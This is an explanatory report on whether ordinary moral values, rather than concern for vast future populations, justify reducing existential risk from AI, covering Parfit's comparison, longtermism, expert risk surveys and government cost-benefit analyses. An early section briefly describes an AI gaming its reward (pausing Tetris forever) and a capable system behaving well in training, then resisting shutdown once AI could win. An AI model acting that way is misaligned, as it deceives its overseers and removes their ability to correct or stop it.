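# Ordinary moral values and existential risk from AI

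## What the question is and why it arose

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people living on under the control of machines or under a tyranny that no one could ever remove. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about either. The best-known moral argument for trying to prevent this appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. But most people give those possible people little weight and care far more about their family, friends and country. The question is whether people with these ordinary values still have reason to try to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI.

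Suppose a mother of two gives each month to her town's food bank and her children's school, and looks after her father at weekends. She rarely thinks about people a thousand years from now, and if pressed she would say that they can look after themselves. In September 2026 she hears that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, has resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that many in the industry privately fear that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low.

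*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, sketches the worry behind such statements. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, but they have found it very hard to write a scoring rule that captures what they want. One system playing Tetris, for example, paused the game forever and so never lost. Mistakes like that do little damage while people can switch the system off. But a far more capable system, acting in the wider world, might learn that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. It would then have reason to behave well in training and resist later, once AI systems together were strong enough to win.

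### Three questions in one

Asking whether the mother "should do something" runs three questions together.

There are three questions here. The first is whether she has any reason to act, even one that other reasons outweigh. She has some reason to answer her neighbour's emails about parking, for example, though most weeks she doesn't. The second is how strong her reason to act is compared with what she already owes her children, her father and the food bank. The third is whether it is up to her or her government to act. Everyone who lives on a flood plain has a strong reason to want a flood barrier, but nobody expects a household to build one.

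Whether reducing the risk of extinction is worth the effort can depend on who is acting and whose lives they count. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mother of two could lower the chance of extinction by one in ten billion by giving up her spare evenings for a year. The benefit to her own children would be negligible. Across the roughly 8 billion people now alive, her effort would save 0.8 of a life on average, which is a great deal for a year of evenings if she should count strangers as much as her own children. A government that could lower the chance by one in a thousand would save 8 million lives on average. In a large country, hundreds of thousands of those would be its own citizens, which would be enough to justify the expense even if the government cared only about them.

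Critics of the usual argument are easy to misread if we confuse whether there is a reason to reduce existential risk with how strong that reason is. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on accountability in AI. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks from AI deserve attention, but reject ranking the prevention of extinction above the rights of people today. So they grant that there is a reason but dispute its strength.

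### The last one per cent

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a larger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, and psychologists have since tested that guess. Parfit himself thought the difference between the last two was very much larger.

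An AI catastrophe can replace the war in this example. If it killed 99% of the 8 billion people alive, 7.92 billion would die and 80 million would survive, a little under the population of Germany. The question is what would be lost if those 80 million died too.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here usually people alive now. Killing the last 1% of humanity then adds 80 million deaths, which is appalling, but is only about one more death for every 99 that have already happened. The survivors' descendants will never exist, so their absence is bad for nobody.

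On an impersonal view, it is also better if more good lives come to exist, whoever lives them, and killing the last 1% would prevent every later generation from existing. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a rough estimate of how many lives that could be. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. That is over a hundred million times the 80 million. The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover and that later lives would be worth living. If 80 million scattered people could never rebuild, the catastrophe that killed 99% would already be an existential one, and killing the survivors would add much less to the loss.

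Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists who work on extinction mostly reason impersonally, and so agree with Parfit, but longtermism doesn't require impersonal reasoning. The mother might want any great-grandchildren she has to inherit a decent climate, and still see no loss to anyone if she has none.

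Longtermism has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, usually counting everyone's welfare equally. Equal counting alone doesn't settle Parfit's comparison, because an effective altruist can reach the person-affecting answer by counting only the living, or the impersonal answer by also counting possible people.

The mother makes neither calculation. She has ordinary values, which here means common moral views that give extra weight to people close to us, recognise duties and rights, and limit how much morality can demand. Partiality means giving some people's interests more weight because of one's relationship to them. In terms of partiality, the catastrophe that kills 99% has already taken nearly everything from her. If each person has an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one member of a household of four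 lives is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Killing the remaining 1% would reduce that chance to zero.

Partiality isn't her only reason to care about the last 80 million deaths, however. Whoever kills these people wrongs each of them, and the earlier deaths don't make those wrongs smaller. A language or a faith might also survive with a few thousand speakers or believers, but it dies with the last of them. How much such losses add is harder to quantify than either of the other answers, and people with ordinary values can disagree about it. But the views differ most over the last 1% and hardly at all over the first 99%, since 7.92 billion deaths are a catastrophe on all of them.

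### How the argument came to lean on the far future

Even if the first 99% is common ground, the argument came to rely on the rest because of who first made it and why. Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, was about what is lost when humanity delays settling the stars. Each century of delay wastes energy that could have supported vast numbers of lives, so someone who wants as much welfare as possible might be expected to favour speed above all. Bostrom replied that safety matters far more, because extinction loses the whole future and delay loses only a small part of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

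A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he applied the same reasoning to the 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save an expected 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential and ranked AI as the largest such risk of the coming century. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, brought longtermism to a general audience with *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Because the same circle of people did much of the early work on AI risk, newcomers often learned about the danger and the philosophy together.

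Müller and Spielkamp define longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should *dominate* decisions about the present. This is the strong form, which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended in 2021. MacAskill argues in his book for the milder claim that the long run is one key priority among others.

Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, find two weaknesses in the argument as a guide for democratic governments. It assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which many people reject. It also supports policies that no electorate would accept. Taken alone, Bostrom's arithmetic would favour a policy that led to the deaths of 50 million living people if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

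Around 2022 some advocates began to argue for reducing AI risk without appealing to future generations. The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Neel Nanda both published essays that year arguing that a high enough chance of death for people now alive is reason enough. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI was one in ten over a century, which is high enough to make the case without counting 10¹⁶ future lives. In 2023 leading researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and didn't mention future generations.

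Researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, which has made the newer argument easier to put to a parent. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. The date moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The answers depend heavily on wording, since researchers asked about the automation of all occupations gave 2098. But 2042 is well within the working lives of the mother's children.

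### How likely people think it is

Ord based his 10% estimate on an even chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Newer estimates come from surveys, forecasting panels and individual researchers, and they measure different things.

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks researchers a general question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). For the December 2024 round, whose results were not published until September 2026, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about one researcher in ten replied. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures: a quarter of respondents said 25% or more.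 Portfolio reports the surveyors' caution that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

The surveys have drawn criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the 2023 round, reported the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a narrower worry, that the result depends on one oddly worded question. It says the 2023 survey used four variants, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This addresses the wording but not the wide disagreement among respondents. By Kauk's count, the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%.

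Forecasting panels use tighter definitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and used a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

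Individual researchers have mostly given higher figures. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former laboratory staff. They include Nanda, who called his own number absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Palisade recruited through its own contacts and interviewed many members of safety teams, so we can't infer from the interviews what laboratory staff in general believe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the researcher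 Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

| Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
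| The same panel, if progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| MIT panel, late 2025 (IDM) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| Hinton (NDTV) | Death of all humans | Potentially within a decade | 10% |
| Hubinger (Common Dreams) | Death of all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
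| Nanda (SMARTmania) | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Irving (SMARTmania) | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*) | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, as reported |

Several sources give a figure of 10%, but for outcomes of very different severity. The MIT panel's catastrophes include a financial loss in which nobody dies. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes disempowerment, which people might survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is much lower than extinction. If AI kills everyone within five years, it has also killed more than 10% of people, so a consistent forecaster who gave the median answers of the institute's panel must put sudden extinction by 2100 at no more than 2% in the slow world and 10% in the fast one. Both limits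 are well below what Irving and Williams believe. IDM notes that forecasters in an earlier tournament by the same institute put the probability of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

None of these numbers is based on past cases, because there are none. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and again got a median of 10%, but thinks the answers probably reflect published polls rather than provide an independent estimate.

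This report often assumes a probability of existential catastrophe from AI, such as 10% this century, and leaves the true figure open. The mother and a longtermist could agree on 10% and still disagree about what she should give up to lower it. When the probability is fixed, more of that disagreement has to come from their values.

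## The case from danger to people alive today

The mother's children could well live into the 2090s. If there is a 10% chance that AI ends or permanently ruins human life this century, nearly all of that danger falls within their lifetimes, and a good part of it within hers. She can worry about it without holding any view on people who don't exist yet. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI could kill you and everyone you know within your lifetime.
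2. The chance of this isn't tiny.
3. People can do something to lower it.
4. So anyone who cares about their own life and the people they love has reason to want it lowered.

Only the conclusion depends on what someone values, and nearly everyone values their own life and their family's, so a person who rejects the argument will usually have to dispute its factual claims about AI. The conclusion gives the mother only a reason to *want* a lower risk. It leaves open how much she should give up for it or do about it herself.

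### Two essays from 2022

Scott Alexander (2022), writing for effective altruists in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thought they made their case harder than necessary by often asking people first to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He pointed instead to a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Given those dates, he wrote, AI that doesn't pursue what people intend might kill "you and everyone you know" if you are under about fifty. He preferred to start with this danger when talking to non-philosophers, because the conversation would then be about whether people really are likely to die soon.

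He admitted that counting future people can change the answer. Suppose you could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or remove a 1% chance of a war that kills all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths, so someone who counts only the living would have no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose to remove the risk of war, because the war would also prevent every later generation from existing.

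Alexander doubted that real choices are often this close. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, and that the best global health charities could save that many for about $30 million. He expected $30 million spent on existential risk to reduce it by much more than one in a million. But if it reduced the risk by only one in ten million, someone who counts only people alive today would do ten times more good by giving the money to the health charities, while a longtermist might still spend it on existential risk.

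William MacAskill, replying to Alexander's essay, agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought it risky to rely on that argument. If progress in AI slowed, people who had joined the effort because they feared for their own lives might leave. Others might decide that AI was worth the risk because safe AI would benefit them so much. He also worried about futures in which people survive but AI locks in bad values, which someone afraid only of dying has less reason to prevent.

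In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), Neel Nanda claimed that a 1% chance of human extinction from AI within his lifetime, or a 0.1% chance from biological threats, is enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20%. He noted that everyone wants bridges and planes to fail far less than 0.1% of the time, to show that small probabilities of disaster matter even to people who never calculate expected values.

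At the time, Nanda worked full-time on AI safety while being highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. He gave significantly more weight to living people than to distant future ones, but this made almost no difference to what he did. It also mattered little to him whether a catastrophe killed literally everyone, including submarine crews and Australian farmers, because the collapse of civilisation seemed bad enough to spend a career preventing. This position is close to the person-affecting answer to Parfit's comparison.

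Still, Nanda kept more of effective altruism than he dropped. He was addressing people who want to do as much good as they can with their careers, and one of his models was Norman Borlaug, a plant breeder whose wheat probably saved over 250 million lives. The mother cares less about strangers than such people do, and one person's career would barely change her own family's odds. So his essay shows that an altruist can leave future people out of the argument, but the mother would need a further reason to give up her job. Nanda also granted that someone could accept his probabilities and reasonably think that climate change, poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem.

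### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI alignment for two decades. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they made a much stronger form of the argument to general readers. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current methods and understanding, then ["everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die"], and they say they don't mean this as hyperbole. The reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people would lose control of such a system by default.

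Readers who accept this don't need to multiply small probabilities by large numbers. Nanda had to explain why a 1% risk should change someone's career. A parent who believes Yudkowsky and Soares expects her children to die if the race continues, and on almost any moral view she should want it stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't too late, and they call for an immediate halt to development. The endorsements on their website suggest they hoped for a wide audience, since they include one from Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, and one from the actor Mark Ruffalo.

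The drawback is that the argument now depends almost entirely on one disputed prediction. A reader who puts the risk at 2% still has a good reason to act, but that reason doesn't come from the claim in the book's title. A worldwide halt would also require far greater sacrifices than extra safety research, so justifying it takes a higher risk or a more effective halt.

### What a government would pay to protect its own citizens

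The mother can want a lower risk, just as she can want a flood barrier, but she has little prospect of providing either herself. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem, because whoever works for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a small share of the benefit. The United States already uses cost-benefit analysis as a standard way to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and Shulman and Thornley apply it to catastrophes.

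The method needs a dollar value for preventing a death, and governments use the value of a statistical life, which doesn't price any particular person's life. Economists estimate it from what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk, either by asking them directly or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

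This argument fits ordinary values fairly well, because it starts from what citizens would pay to protect themselves and allows a government to put its own people first.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and assume that it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe over the next ten years by 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people for most of that time, so in a catastrophe each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is:

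0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 lives saved on average

At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. But cost-benefit analysis counts later benefits for less than immediate ones, because people prefer to have things sooner and could have invested the money meanwhile. Shulman and Thornley use a rate of 7% a year, the highest that US agencies have to consider. They also suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade:

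$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the test even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or to anyone not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be conservative. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and with the Department of Transportation's main figure and a lower discount rate, the benefits are about 20 times the cost.

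| | Cautious version | Less cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in ten-year risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by $400 billion cost | 1.6 | 20 |

Other countries would benefit too, so the United States has a reason to ask them to share the cost. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that achieved the same 0.1-point cut would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worth funding for a group of countries that split the cost.

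### Testing the sum

The risk estimates behind the package are mostly Toby Ord's. Over the next hundred years, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1.85% a decade. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

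The calculation uses only the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, not these estimates. The estimates matter because they make the cut look modest, at little more than a twentieth of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley support the cut with a thought experiment, not a measurement. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would take more space than they have.

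The break-even threshold may be low, but the cautious version has little room for error. If only living Americans count, the package breaks even at a cut of about 0.077 points, so it fails if the true effect is half the assumed one. The less cautious inputs leave much more room, because with them the package breaks even at about 0.025 points when all Americans count.

The gap between benefit and cost also narrows when benefits are valued in a different way. Health economists often judge a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as less. At $100,000 per QALY, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. American researchers have often used $50,000, which would halve the benefit and leave it below the cost of the package. Shulman and Thornley reply that nobody has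 updated the $50,000 figure for inflation or rising incomes since the 1990s, and that even at that figure many of the individual measures would be worth their cost.

A bigger limitation for anyone interested in AI is that most of the proposed spending is not for AI. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, some $300 billion is for pandemic measures, including a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear measures account for at most $10 billion, and AI safety and governance for at most another $10 billion. The conclusion that governments should spend hundreds of billions on preventing catastrophes is therefore mainly about pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley do not separately estimate how far the AI work would lower the risk.

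Their inputs allow a rough test of the AI work alone. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, then $10 billion is worth spending to cut it by about 0.002 points, or one in 50,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% a decade, so $10 billion is worth spending on AI safety and governance if it removes about one five-hundredth of that decade's risk. That is much easier to believe than the claim about the whole package. It assumes that the work helps, though, and some people in the field doubt that everything called safety research makes a catastrophe less likely.

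### Can anyone know the probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. They accept that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society. But *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that no forecaster can justify that figure, or any other, to the people who would bear the burden of acting on it.

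We can't estimate the chance of humanity losing control of AI from earlier cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. There are no earlier cases, and the extinction of other animals and the industrial revolution are poor guides. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore depend on personal judgement, and they vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 12% or more. Among forecasters with strong track records on other questions, the median was 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other,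 but few people changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right. A forecaster who knew the true probability of everything but never gave a figure below 1% would badly exaggerate every one-in-a-million danger. But these dangers are so rare that he would hardly lose any points for it. On a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he is worse than a forecaster who always gives the true probability.

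They also object on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose a definite loss on some companies and users for a speculative benefit.

In reply to the first part of this, Shulman and Thornley say the estimates don't have to be accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. By the test above, at a 0.38% chance by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade, $10 billion of AI work still pays for itself if it removes about 4% of the risk. So the disagreement between the typical expert and the typical forecaster matters less than it seems. But if the true risk were one in a million a decade, removing all of it would be worth only about $500 million to living Americans, and most of the $10 billion would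 be wasted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records applies to the difference between a risk of around 1% and one of around one in a million. To show that the risk from AI is above the threshold and the risk of an alien invasion isn't, an advocate needs evidence about AI itself, such as how systems behave when their goals conflict with their instructions, and not just a survey of other people's estimates.

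Narayanan and Kapoor go further and conclude that restrictive policies would probably increase existential risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can say with confidence that the risk is high, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions would raise it either. He favoured policies that do some good across a range of possible risks. Research funding fits that description better than a worldwide halt, since spending $10 billion over a decade would cost each American about $3 a year and take away nobody's freedom to build or use anything.

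### How large should the budget be?

Shulman and Thornley test a package with a fixed price. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what the United States should spend in total. He starts from a calculation much like theirs. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the country produces per person in a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

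He then builds a model in which a typical person decides how much income to give up over a decade to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of it. The person should keep spending until another dollar is worth more as consumption than as safety. In the main version:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- half of it would remain however much people spent;
- spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest;
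- nobody cares about future generations.

In the model, optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP every year. This falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

Because every input is uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He found some of the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares' book interesting but said that nobody has to believe in a 90%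 chance of doom to want large-scale action, since a 1% chance is enough.

However, the model's figures look too high for its own inputs. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations appear to measure the value of life in years of income but count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years are counted, the main version supports no spending at a 1% risk, and gives 15.8% only when the risk is 10%. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is probably too high as well.

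Jones's opening calculation doesn't depend on the model. An American who values safety at the usual rate should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to eliminate a 1% risk of death. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes, and the two analyses differ widely on this. In the main version of Jones's model, spending a full year's GDP, roughly $29 trillion, cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to cut risk by at least 0.1 points, though that money is spread over three kinds of catastrophe. If they are closer to the truth, even a purely selfish electorate should want to spend much more than governments do now. If Jones's figure is right and the risk is around 1%, the same electorate could reasonably spend nothing.

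### How much further longtermists would go

All of this spending stops where the benefit to living citizens no longer covers the cost. A government that accepted the argument from the far future would have reason to keep spending beyond that point. Shulman and Thornley imagine it paying scientists large salaries to leave any field that added even slightly to the risk, and building underground colonies whose residents never come out and train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley think no electorate would accept these policies, and they see clear moral objections to imposing them anyway.

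They also think the extra money would achieve fairly little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and reduce the overall risk to 0.5%. An early-warning system that halved the second chance would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points on its own, but by only 0.25 points once the laboratories are safer.

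Ord rejects the claim that longtermism leads to extreme policies. He points out that many people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, yet hardly any of them infer that a government may impose vast sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. Someone can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they were born, and still accept limits on what the state may take from one person to benefit another. Longtermists can also consider what voters will accept. In *The Precipice* he proposed raising world spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, to a little more than the world spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible long-run target.

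Shulman and Thornley answered that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to the huge number of people who might live in the future. They agree that other versions needn't go too far. They still object that an official can't use these versions to work out how much a measure must lower the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. This seems right, but it is narrower than their original criticism. A longtermist who accepts Ord's limits can't calculate a budget from them, but can still support any budget that voters accept.

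Shulman and Thornley would use the same method to account for concern for future people, since cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which would save few of the people alive today but might allow the survivors of a catastrophe to rebuild.

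## Reasons from family, tradition, human survival and consent

Cost-benefit analysis can include what Americans would pay for the sake of later generations, but it doesn't explain why they would pay. The mother who gives to her town's food bank might pay because she hopes for grandchildren and wants her church, which is older than her country, to continue. She would also be furious to learn that a company had risked her children's lives without asking anyone. She can care about all this and still think that the number of people who ever live doesn't matter in itself.

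### Ties that reach forward

Suppose a mother has children aged eight and ten in 2026. If they have children at about thirty, and those children do the same, her first great-grandchildren will be born in the late 2070s and could live past 2160. If she reaches ninety, she may hold one of them. Ordinary concern for family therefore already extends more than a century ahead.

How far this reason extends to later generations depends on how quickly a parent's concern fades. Suppose everyone has two children, and she cares about each descendant half as much as about each member of the generation before. Her total concern for each generation then stays the same, because two children at full weight, four grandchildren at half weight and eight great-grandchildren at quarter weight all come to 2. A thousand generations therefore matter five hundred times as much as two. But if her concern for each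 descendant falls to a third with each generation, all the descendants she will ever have matter only as much as six children (2 + 4/3 + 8/9 + … = 6). Most parents couldn't say which of these is closer to what they feel.

The sum also assumes that the descendants will exist, and she may see no loss if they don't. Many parents do long for grandchildren, though, and the philosopher Toby Handfield considers such longings important. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour a quicker end.

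People also have ties to groups whose members they have mostly never met. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, describes traditions as practices that people maintain to preserve what they value beyond a single life or generation. For some people, he thinks, the survival of their nation or clan matters nearly as much as the survival of those they love. That survival lets them imagine the future as a place where they would still be at home, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers. Someone who feels this way has a reason to prevent extinction even if they have no children.

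But loyalty to a nation doesn't always favour caution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country that stays out of the race to build powerful AI has a 20% chance of falling under a rival's permanent control and a 5% chance of dying out with everyone else. If it joins the race, the chance of foreign control falls to 5% and the chance of extinction rises to 10%. A patriot who sees either outcome as the end of his nation will want to race, because racing cuts their combined chance from 25% to 15%. Someone who thinks extinction is more than three times as bad as foreign rule will want to hold back.

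### Things worth preserving

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives two reasons for preventing extinction that don't depend on how many people will live later. He takes the first from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Some 10,000 generations have handed down language, farming, medicine and law. We can't repay them, but we can pass on what they gave us, and a generation that let it all end would fail its ancestors as well as its descendants. The second reason concerns character. Ord treats humanity as a single agent that can be wise or foolish, and thinks its readiness to risk everything for short-term gain shows a lack of patience and prudence that we would criticise in a person.

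The mother would probably recognise both thoughts, but it is hard to base a budget on them. Her ancestors disagreed about what was worth handing on, and she could feel that helping to repair the church roof honours her debt to them. It is also a little unfair to call humanity reckless when a few companies and governments make the decisions and most people have no say.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a conservative bias towards keeping what is valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* distinguishes three grounds for this bias. Someone may value a thing because of their own relationship to it, as a widow values her wedding ring. People may also value a thing as the particular thing it is, whoever owns it, as they might value a medieval bridge that engineers could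 easily improve on. And it may be right to accept some things as given rather than treat the whole world as material to be shaped.

Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers consider humanity itself a proper object of this attitude. If they are right, replacing us with happier or cleverer beings could not make up for our extinction.

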